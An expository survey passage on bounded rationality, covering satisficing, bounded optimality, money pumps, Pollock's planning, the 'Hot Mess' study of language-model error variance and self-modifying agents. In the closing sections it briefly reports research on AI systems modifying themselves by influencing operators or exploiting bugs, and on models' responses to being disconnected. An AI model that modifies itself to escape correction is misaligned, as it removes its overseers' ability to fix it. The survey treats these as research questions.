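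His proof uses a menu that can be described as a raffle. The organiser will draw one ball from 100, numbered 1 to 100. A player fills in 98 cards, and each winning card pays £1. On card 1 she can back either ball 1 or the pair 99 and 100, on card 2 either ball 2 or the same pair, and so on. She values her total winnings at their square root, so £4 is worth only twice as much to her as £1.

If her utility function is a sum over cards, she judges each card by itself. Two balls are better than one, so she backs the pair every time. This gives her a 2% chance of £98, which is worth 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

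A *greedy* method does much better. The player fills in the cards in order, choosing whatever adds the most value to the cards already filled in, as if the later ones could win nothing. On card 1 the pair adds 0.02 and ball 1 adds 0.01, so she backs the pair. On card 2, backing the pair again would only raise a possible win from £1 to £2, which adds 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008. Ball 2 adds 0.01, so she backs ball 2. The same comparison applies to every later card.

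| Method | Cards backing the pair | Cards backing their own ball | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each card separately | 98 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Back a different ball on every card | 0 | 98 | 0.98 |
| Greedy | 1 | 97 | 0.99 |

The greedy method achieves the best possible result here. With 10,000 balls and 9,998 cards, judging each card separately yields only 0.02, while the greedy method yields almost 1. Camara proved that the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best expected payoff if the objective, like the square root, never falls as winnings rise and has diminishing returns.

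But no continuous utility function fits the greedy player's choices, because she lets the slightest advantage on an early card outweigh any loss on later ones. Suppose she can back either balls 1 to 51 or balls 52 to 100 on card 1, but has to back balls 1 to 51 on card 2. She chooses balls 1 to 51 on card 1 as well, because 51 chances are better than 49. That gives her a 51% chance of £2, with an expected utility of 0.72, when she could have had £1 for certain, with a utility of 1. If she had filled in card 2 first, she would have chosen the certain pound.

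Other methods are inconsistent in different ways. The player can work out a consistent plan and a greedy plan, value each, and take the better one. She then never does worse than the consistent method and is still guaranteed at least half of the best payoff, but she appears to apply different standards to different menus. For the person who can eat only one piece of fruit, Camara gives a method that chooses partly at random and guarantees about 63% of the best payoff.

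The trilemma assumes that no polynomial-time program can solve 3-SAT, even with a hint of polynomial length for each problem size. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and still open. One step in the 2021 proof relies on the limit on interactions that the new algorithms have undermined. A looser limit follows from the open conjecture by the same kind of translation. It should be enough, because the guaranteed share still shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows.

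Critics object that these results concern the worst case. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara replies with an algorithm that solves 99% of problems in a minute and takes a year over the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and accept something worse in the remaining 1%. Her choices would be tractable but not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. He concludes that the objection is a reason to change the definition of rationality. The theorems also limit only how well a fast method can work across all menus. An agent can still choose perfectly from any finite set of menus by memorising the answers.

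### The best policy can include a worse action

An ideal agent's best policy takes the best action at every step, as the Bellman equation requires. *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, an online post, argues that this no longer holds when thinking uses up limited resources. It gives a guessing game as an example. A hash function scrambles a string so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover the original. The agent sees the scrambled version of a string of 128 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) and has to guess how many times "e" appears in the original. In the post's example, the answer is 10.

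There are $2^{512}$ possible strings, so an agent can store the answers to only a tiny fraction of them. For nearly all the others, its best option is to give the same guess each time. On average, one in 16 of a string's 128 digits is an "e", so the best guess is 8. (The post gives 32 because it divides the 512 bits by 16 instead of the 128 digits.) The best policy therefore almost certainly answers 8 to the string in the example, although 10 would be the better action. A commenter noticed that the post's hash function, SHA-3, can turn several strings into the same output, so "the original" may not be unique. A scrambling function that never does this would fix the example.

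The scrambled string and the function together determine the original, so a logically omniscient agent would be certain of the answer 10. Given what the agent knows, 8 is the best action only if the agent may be ignorant of what its own information implies.

Limited time creates the same gap in a less artificial way. A chess player has an hour for 40 moves. Finding the best tenth move might take her 50 minutes, so a good policy is to play a decent move after two minutes. She could make the Bellman equation hold again by treating the clock and her unfinished calculations as part of the situation, and each further minute of thought as an action. But she would then have a larger planning problem to solve before every move. The post concludes that only a bounded agent's whole policy can be rational or irrational, not a single action. *Bounded optimality* is a similar standard for judging agents.

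### Professor Procrastinate

A plan can also fail because the agent won't carry it out. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) describes Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate one. Suppose his review is worth 10, the other person's is worth 5, and having no review is worth 0.

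Possibilists hold that Professor Procrastinate should accept the invitation to write a review, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he should decline, because he would not write the review if he accepted. They disagree about which value function to use. Possibilists give accepting its optimal value of 10, while actualists give it 0, the value that follows from how he will really act. Jackson and Pargetter endorse the odd result that he ought to accept and write the review, but ought not to accept.

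Possibilists object that this lets Procrastinate use his own laziness as an excuse. An actualist can answer that he is still at fault for being someone who wouldn't write the review, and that accepting would only make the readers suffer for it. The objection is weaker against an agent whose limits aren't its fault. Procrastinate could write the review if he tried, but the agent in the guessing game couldn't find the 10 however hard it tried.

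If the chance that he writes the review is $p$, accepting is worth $10p$, so he should accept only if $p$ is above one half. He therefore has to predict his own behaviour, perhaps by counting how many of his past reviews he finished. A chess player has the same problem when she considers a sharp line that wins only if she finds five difficult moves in a row. If she is likely to miss one of them, she may do better with a quieter line that is worth less under perfect play.

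### Will exploitation make agents coherent?

According to a well-known argument, capable agents will nevertheless end up coherent, because others could exploit them if they didn't. Bales (2023) examines this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* as a prediction about future AI systems with at least human abilities, and traces it to the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The simplest case is an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny for each exchange and end up with the apple it started with, three pence poorer. Such a series of trades is called a *money pump*. The general argument uses a theorem that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences obey four axioms:

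- Completeness: for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of some third option into both doesn't change this.

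If every agent that breaks an axiom is vulnerable to a money pump, and sufficiently capable agents avoid money pumps, then sufficiently capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility. Bales rejects both premises and doubts that the conclusion would be informative.

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. It may be making a poor bargain, but it isn't certain to lose. This matters for the trilemma because continuity is the axiom the greedy player breaks. She does far better in the raffle than a player who obeys expected utility theory, and no known money pump works against her. The methods that vary their standard with the menu, or choose at random, depart further from the theory and could be easier to exploit. Some philosophers also dispute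 the money pump for completeness, though Bales suspects that it works as a prediction about behaviour.

The premise that capable agents will avoid exploitation depends on developers and competition removing harmful weaknesses. Bales replies that successful institutions often remain exploitable. Suppose a company's three-member board decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Companies evidently find that the benefits of voting outweigh the risk of exploitation. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because simple preferences are easier to keep consistent.

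A weakness does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent against fraud, threats or a better-informed trader. Safety from money pumps may be worth little, as the raffle shows. A player who backs the pair on every card because she is indifferent to risk is perfectly coherent, but by the square-root standard she gets a fifth of what she could have had.

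Consistency also takes effort that an agent could use to learn more about the world. An agent with circular preferences also has reason not to build a coherent successor, because the successor would have to lack at least one of the agent's preferences. For example, if the agent prefers an apple to a carrot but its successor prefers the carrot, the successor will pay to exchange an apple for a carrot, which the agent regards as a loss.

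The largest obstacle to full coherence is computation. Some theorists say that an agent need not calculate expected utilities if it behaves *as if* it did. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that if a model's recommendations are intractable to compute, an agent that always follows them has solved an intractable problem, however it works internally. Bales accepts that this is a real difficulty but does not think it is decisive, because an agent can describe the world more coarsely or approximate the ideal behaviour.

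Camara's results suggest that these remedies can work against each other. With a coarse enough description, an agent can compute exactly consistent choices, but it then maximises something other than what it cares about. A good approximation to its real objective may require choices that fit no utility function. Competition that rewards results could therefore push an agent away from exact consistency. Logical induction offers more modest protection, since a logical inductor's beliefs are incoherent on any given day, but no polynomial-time trader can profit from this without limit. An agent may need protection only from opponents that are also bounded.

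Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion might not help us predict anything. The agent that paid three pence to get its apple back may simply value a banana most at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. An observer with enough freedom to choose the utilities can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Bales concludes that the theory is informative only if we have independent grounds for thinking that an agent's utility function is of a certain kind. Camara's theorems avoid this problem because he fixes in advance what counts as an outcome and requires the same utility function to explain the agent's choices from every menu.

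Bales still thinks a weaker version of the argument is plausible. The risk of exploitation may lead capable systems to behave roughly like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that they meet often and that others are likely to exploit.

### Inconsistent errors in AI systems

An agent can also be inconsistent by doing different things on different attempts at the same task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this in language models by examining whether their errors were systematic, as if the model were pursuing the wrong goal, or varied from one attempt to the next.

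They split a model's average error on a task into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

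For programming tasks, they scored each attempt by which automatic tests the model's code passed. The arithmetic for a single test is simple.

| Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

On a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% becomes more "incoherent" by this measure. A high figure therefore doesn't mean a model often behaves erratically.

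Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These models were current in summer 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

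In all these settings, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The arithmetic of the pass rate doesn't explain this on the programming tasks, because total error generally rose with the number of actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had clearly higher error-incoherence, with little difference in accuracy. Averaging answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged, so the average of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of one. An agent that can't undo its actions often can't average over several attempts.

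Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and somewhat less systematic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that training a system on a badly chosen goal would still produce systematic errors.

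RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that readers would take "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. A very capable model whose tiny errors came almost entirely from variance would score as highly incoherent but could still be dangerous, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also pointed out that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models had *lower* error-incoherence in four of five groups of questions, and argued that none of the results supported conclusions about superintelligent systems.

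In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the study's researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent and call the effect of task length their most robust finding. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the wider conclusions, arguing that measured trends are likely to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

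*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. On some questions, a long chain of reasoning may make more of the answers look plausible than a short one. Answers would then vary more with longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

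Variable errors are not the same as incoherent preferences. An agent that always exchanges apple for banana, banana for carrot and carrot for apple has no variance, yet no fixed ranking of the three fruits explains its choices. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye has only variance, but her target is clear. Hägele and colleagues also report an earlier survey that addressed preferences more directly. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey recorded the impressions of only eleven people, and intelligent agents may only look less coherent because they pursue more goals, and more complicated ones, than an observer can easily describe.

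## Standards of rationality for agents that cannot maximise

No limited agent can always find the best action or keep all its choices consistent, so saying that an agent falls short of that ideal is not much of a criticism. A useful standard would separate good decisions from bad ones among those the agent could have made given its limits.

Suppose a diner opens a menu with 100 dishes, and the waiter will leave in ten seconds. The diner needs one second to read each dish and judge how much she would enjoy it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Until she reads a dish, every score is equally likely, and she won't order one she hasn't read. The best dish on such a menu scores 99 on average, and an agent without limits would order it. The diner can read at most ten dishes, and the best of ten scores 91 on average.

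### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon set out to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with an agent that has only the information and computing capacity of a real organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later, and it now covers a wide range of theories.

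Simon's agent has an *aspiration level*, the lowest result it would be content with. It examines its options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level, a method called *satisficing*. With an aspiration level of 80, the diner orders the first dish that scores at least 80, or the best of the ten if none does. On average she examines 4.5 dishes and gets a score of 88.

Satisficing can save a great deal of work. For two chess positions, Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves could be played in about $10^{24}$ ways. By looking for a line that led to a clearly won position, instead of the best line, he needed to examine fewer than 100. The method also works when the agent can't put different goods on one scale. Someone comparing jobs can set a separate minimum for salary, climate and prestige, and accept the first job that meets all three.

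Setting a separate acceptable level for each feature can lead an agent to choose a worse option. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this with someone booking a hotel. She wants a room under $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She turns down an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, then takes a barely acceptable one near the top of her price range. Under her rule, the money saved can't make up for the extra mile, $149 is as good as $100, and anything she didn't list, such as a rewards programme, doesn't count. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side.

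Critics also complain that satisficing doesn't specify where the level comes from. A diner with a level of 10 follows the rule as faithfully as one with a level of 80, but she usually orders the first dish she reads and gets a score of about 55. Simon answered that the level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it doesn't. An agent that fails can also look for new options, and Simon calls it more persistent the more it does this instead of lowering its level. Adjusting the level helps a diner who eats out every week, but not one who has a single menu and ten seconds to choose.

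In an appendix, Simon showed how to calculate the best level for someone selling a house. Each day the seller should accept any offer above what she could expect to get by waiting. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to sell by the fourth day. On the fourth day she has to take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on the third day she should accept anything above $15,000. If she reaches the third day, she can therefore expect $16,250 on average, so that is her level for the second day. By the same reasoning, her level for the first day is about $16,950. The calculation is short, but it requires her to know the probability of every future offer. Simon thought a real seller would start high, watch the offers and adjust her price without calculating any probabilities.

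### The cost of thinking

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard that does determine a level. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 computer science paper by Russell and Subramanian, quotes his definition: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

Suppose each second costs the diner two points because her friends are hungry. If the best dish so far scores $b$, the next one beats it with probability $(100-b)/100$, and then by $(100-b)/2$ on average. Reading it is therefore worth

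$$\frac{(100-b)^2}{200}$$

points. This equals the cost of two points when $b$ is 80, so she should stop as soon as she finds a dish that scores 80 or more.

| Rule | Dishes read | Score of the dish | Score minus cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first 60 | 2.5 | 79.8 | 74.9 |
| Stop at the first 80 | 4.5 | 88.1 | 79.2 |
| Stop at the first 95 | 8.0 | 90.8 | 74.8 |
| Always read six | 6.0 | 85.7 | 73.7 |
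| Always read ten | 10.0 | 90.9 | 70.9 |

But the diner also needs time to work out the level of 80. If the algebra takes four seconds, she loses eight points and gains only about four compared with settling on 60, so she would do better to skip it. To know this in advance, she would have to estimate how much the algebra would gain her, which takes more thought, and she could ask whether that is worthwhile too.

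*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets an exercise about someone who can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which turn is better and then take it. If calculating takes any effort, taking the better turn immediately is better than calculating, because the calculation leads to the same turn later. This is little help to a person who doesn't know which turn is better, a problem an ideal agent never has.

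Thorstad describes the regress as a series of ever larger decision problems. The diner first has to choose a dish. A fuller description of her problem includes the methods she could use to choose a dish, a still fuller one includes the ways she could choose among those methods, and so on. Some theorists have looked for a solution at the limit of such a series. Thorstad reports that Philippe Mongin found one only for an agent whose deliberation picks the same action whatever the world is like, which would mean ignoring all evidence. Thorstad also notes that each further problem takes more effort to solve and soon adds little, so the later ones are less and less relevant to what a limited agent faces.

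Russell and Subramanian find a related fault in Good's standard, at least if the standard applies to one decision at a time. Good applied it to a chess program that examines positions before it moves. As they read him, the program should examine whichever positions would lead it to the best move it could find within its time limit. But identifying those positions may take far more computing than examining them. On the same reading, the diner should have started with the best dish on the menu and ordered it after one second. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that Good may have meant something broader.

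### The best program for the machine

Their own standard applies to programs instead of single decisions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best program that its machine can run in the environments it is likely to face:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\, U\bigl(\text{effects}(l, M, E)\bigr).$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$. The "effects" are everything that happens when program $l$ runs on $M$ in $E$, and $U$ is their utility. The utility function defines the designer's problem, and the agent does not need to contain it.

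The formula has no separate penalty for time spent thinking. If a chess program thinks too long, it loses on time, and its utility is lower because it lost. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with the usual aim of AI research in their day, a program that eventually returns the right answer. A chess program of this kind will choose the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long.

The standard stops the regress by moving the maximisation from the agent to its designer. A program may spend some of its time deciding how long to think, or even whether to decide. The designer judges the whole program, including these decisions, by what the agent ends up doing, so the agent doesn't have to justify its method before using it.

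If the diner's "machine" can run any of the rules in the table, stopping at the first 80 is the best of them, and no other rule does better. Satisficing can therefore be bounded-optimal, with an aspiration level set by the designer. The best rule depends on the machine, though. If she could only decide in advance how many dishes to read, she should read six. If there were no penalty for time spent before the waiter left, she should read all ten.

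Which program is best also depends on the designer's probabilities. If the designer is certain which combination opens the lock with 30 dials, the best program dials it without any reasoning. If every combination is equally likely and a failed attempt gives no hint, all programs that try the same number of combinations without repeats are equally good. An agent running one of them could be bounded-optimal even though it would almost certainly fail to open the lock.

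Simon and many later theorists have said that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this requires us to judge the method and its result alike. He gives the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people read "$1 more than the ball" as "$1" and quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5 cents. It can be sensible to trust quick answers most of the time, even though some will be wrong, because checking every one would take too much effort. But 10 cents still looks like a mistake. Both judgements are compatible with bounded optimality as Russell and Subramanian define it, because it is a standard only for the agent's program, not for each choice the program makes.

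### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian calculated bounded-optimal programs for a machine that sorts letters. A neural network reads the postcode on each letter, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. It has to do this before the next letter arrives, or it jams. The machine has several networks to choose from, and slower ones are more accurate. A network that runs for $t$ seconds is right with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59% for one second, 83% for two, 93% for three and 97% for four.

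If the next letter always arrives after a known time, the best program runs the single most accurate network that finishes by then. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program runs the single network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, for example, the three-second network is best.

In another version of the problem, the next letter arrives at a random time and a signal marks its arrival. The machine can run several networks one after another, and when the signal comes, it uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. If none has finished, it sends the current letter to a reject bin.

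Suppose the signal is equally likely to come at any time in the first ten seconds, and a rejected letter is as bad as a misread one. The best single network is the two-second one. It finishes 80% of the time and sorts 67% of all letters correctly. But the machine can do better by running the one-second, three-second and four-second networks in that order, which finish after one, four and eight seconds. It then has no answer for 10% of letters, the first network's answer for 30%, the second's for 40% and the third's for 20%. Altogether it sorts

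$$0.3 \times 0.593 + 0.4 \times 0.933 + 0.2 \times 0.973 = 0.746,$$

or about 75%, correctly. The first network provides a quick answer in case the signal comes early, although its work is wasted whenever a later network finishes.

In their simulations, Russell and Subramanian used 40 networks with running times from one to 40 seconds, and scored the machine on accuracy, rejected letters and speed. It did best when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. They also tested two rules of thumb for choosing a single network. Choosing one that finishes in time for half the letters worked well only when letters arrived very quickly, and choosing one that finishes in time for 90% worked well only when they arrived more slowly. The best sequence beat a single network by the most when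 the gaps between letters varied most. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a limited agent in an unpredictable world should generally have several responses ready, from crude to sophisticated.

A designer doesn't have to test every sequence. An optimal sequence never needs to run a more accurate network before a less accurate one, which leaves about a trillion possible selections from 40 networks. A method like the gardener's backward calculation finds the best one in roughly a million steps by reusing the values of shorter sequences.

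### Who finds the best program?

The best program for a given machine is usually hard to find. A chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory is one of $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified the best one. Finding it could be much harder than finding a good move in a game, so a standard that requires the best program may have replaced a hard problem with a harder one.

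Part of the answer is that a designer can spend years on a program that then makes millions of decisions in seconds. A program can also be bounded-optimal without anyone having proved it. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do. But a designer who wants to meet the standard also has limited time and has to decide how much of it to spend looking for a better program, so the regress continues for the designer even though it has stopped for the agent.

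Russell and Subramanian's main reply is to relax the standard, as complexity theorists do when they ignore constant factors in running times. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if it would do at least as well as any other program, provided it had a machine some fixed number of times faster. More exactly, let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times faster. The program $l$ qualifies if there is a fixed $k$ such that

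$$V^*(l, kM, n) \geq V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n$ above some size.

This looser standard makes it possible to build a program for a deadline that nobody knows in advance. The designer takes good programs for known deadlines of one, two, four and eight seconds, and so on, and runs them in order until time is up. Suppose each program is the best for its own deadline, and the actual deadline is five seconds. The eight-second program gives at least as good an answer as the best five-second program. Running all the programs up to that one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or less than four on a machine four times as fast. The same arithmetic works for any deadline, so a machine four times as fast is enough to do at least as well as the best program for that deadline on the original machine.

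A factor of four matters little for the hardest problems. On the lock, it makes less difference than one extra dial. But the method first needs a good program for each known deadline, and finding those programs can be as hard as before. Russell and Subramanian also admit that the guarantee would mean little if $k$ were enormous.

The designer may also have to learn parts of the program from experience, which adds a further source of error. Suppose each learned network's accuracy is within 0.02 of the best for its running time, and the designer's estimates of these accuracies are off by at most 0.01. With high probability, the program assembled from these networks then falls short of the best by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The estimation error counts twice for the same reason that errors in a planner's model do.

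### Improving a plan piece by piece

The letter-sorting machine starts afresh with each letter, but most agents have many plans under way at once. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that such agents can't choose between plans by comparing expected values.

If a rational agent must adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher value, it will almost never adopt one. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivering it to the first is worth 10 while delivering it to the second is worth 9. If recharging its battery is worth another 5, then delivering to the second office and recharging afterwards is worth 14. This plan rules out simply delivering to the first office and has a higher value. Delivering to the first office and then recharging is worth 15, but some longer plan will be worth more still.

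Forbidding plans that combine unrelated goals would not solve the problem, because sometimes the combination matters. Pollock imagines a truck that can carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, at some risk to its springs. Carrying both at once is worth more than carrying either alone, but two separate trips may be better still. An agent can't see this without considering both trips together.

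The comparison would make sense if every plan covered the rest of the agent's life, since nobody could then extend one. But Savage had already called it ridiculous to expect a person to choose such a plan, and Pollock agrees, because an agent with only 300 yes-or-no features to notice would have to plan for about $10^{90}$ situations.

Pollock adds a puzzle that people find easy. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten. Each block removed earns $100, and each push costs $2. The player has 300 turns to push a button, and can pay $1 between turns to see which blocks remain. A complete policy for this game would cover more than $10^{744}$ states of knowledge. Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button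 once and never look. The first push of a button earns 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average. A block that remains after that must be greasy, so pushing its button again would earn only $8 on average. None of the planning programs Pollock had surveyed some years earlier could solve the puzzle.

Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*, which says nothing about situations that none of those plans covers. It judges a possible change $C$ by the difference it makes to the expected value of the whole master plan $M$:

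$$\text{MEV}(C, M) = \text{EV}(M \text{ with } C) - \text{EV}(M).$$

The agent should make the change if this difference is positive. A change can add some plans and delete others. For example, a driver who decides to fill up at a cheaper petrol station she has discovered has to drop her plan to use the station she had first chosen, because she can fill the tank only once. An agent that had planned to carry the gold and silver together can replace that plan with two trips. The agent acts on the best plan it has found so far and keeps looking for improvements, but it never reaches a final, optimal plan.

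Pollock distinguishes his rule from satisficing. A satisficing diner rejects dishes below her aspiration level and stops looking when she finds one above it. Pollock's diner provisionally chooses the first dish worth eating, replaces it whenever she finds a better one, and orders the best of the ten when the waiter turns to go. She needs no aspiration level, and with a fixed deadline she does as well as possible. But when she loses two points each second, Pollock's rule gives her no reason to stop at 80, because it evaluates changes she has already found, not the search for more.

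The approach also depends on plans rarely interfering with one another. Pollock assumes that the value of two plans together is usually the sum of their values, that an agent can detect the exceptions with a feasible amount of reasoning, and that it can often repair them without starting again. When he wrote the paper, he thought it was too early to build a planner on these principles. Changing a few digits on the lock doesn't help unless the rest are already right. Even in easier problems, the result can depend on which improvements the agent happens to think of first, as it did for the greedy player in Camara's raffle.

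Pollock's argument shows that agents can't compare all possible plans, not that they should give up comparing the plans they have thought of. The robot that has considered all four plans can take the one worth 15, and Pollock's rule would lead it to the same choice.

### When small mistakes grow

By any of these standards, a rational agent will sometimes make mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that one of the guarantees for ideal agents does not hold even approximately for agents that make small mistakes.

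Tom Everitt and others proved in 2016 that an ideal agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself, as long as it foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function. Tětek and colleagues use the same model, in which the agent chooses both an action and the policy that will choose its next action, but their agent falls slightly short of the best choice.

Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 at each step, and each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the most it can earn is 10. Its choices at the start are always within 0.1 of the best possible total. It adopts a series of policies that collect the full reward for 44 steps and nothing after that. Viewed from the start, everything after step 44 is worth only $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, so losing it is within the permitted error. But once the agent reaches step 45, it loses everything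 it could still have earned.

In general, if the error at the start is at most $\varepsilon$ and each reward has weight $\gamma$ relative to the one before, the expected loss from step $t$ onward can be as large as about

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The first term grows exponentially with $t$, until the loss reaches the most that the agent could earn. In the example, the loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23, and the maximum of 10 from step 45. An agent of the same kind that can't modify itself never loses more than 0.1 from any step onward, because it has to meet the same standard in every situation it reaches. The self-modifying agent has replaced the policy that met this standard with others that don't.

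Imperfect knowledge doesn't have this effect. Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too little patience. These agents lose value too, but being able to modify themselves doesn't increase their worst-case loss. For example, an agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. It judges every change to itself using its nearly correct knowledge and never makes one that looks worse by that measure.

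The decay depends on discounting. If all rewards counted equally over a fixed number of steps, a loss at the end would matter as much at the start as it does when it happens, and could never exceed $\varepsilon$. With discounting, the agent may not regard the decay as a problem, since it gives up at most 0.1 as judged from the start. The decay is a problem for people who care about the later steps and introduced the discount only to make planning easier. A firm could decline in a similar way if its founder chose a successor with the next ten years in mind and each successor did the same.

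These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any time, that its utility function neither rewards nor penalises doing so, and that nobody outside can correct it. They were thinking of future AI systems, which might change themselves indirectly by influencing their operators or exploiting bugs. They also suggest studying agents that can reason explicitly about their own limits, and say these might be more reluctant to modify themselves.

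## What goes wrong when an estimate of value becomes the target

A bounded agent rarely knows what its plans are worth, so it usually looks for the plan with the highest estimated value. Whether this works depends on how good the estimates are and how hard the agent searches.

Suppose a manager is filling one job. She might know exactly how well each applicant would do it, or she might have only an interview score. She might consider five applicants or thousands.

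| | Weak search (five applicants) | Strong search (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Hires someone decent and knows how good they are | Hires someone close to the best there is |
| Estimated value | Usually gains a little and is slightly disappointed | May gain a lot, gain nothing or do harm, depending on the errors |

Searching further with exact values takes more time but never leads to a worse choice, because a new applicant replaces the favourite only if she would do the job better. But when the choice depends on interview scores, a new applicant replaces the favourite if she *looks* better, and each extra applicant is another chance for a large error. A weak search seldom comes across the rare applicants whose scores are far too high, while a strong search finds them and tends to rank them first. Strong search is therefore dangerous when values are estimated, though it isn't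 always harmful.

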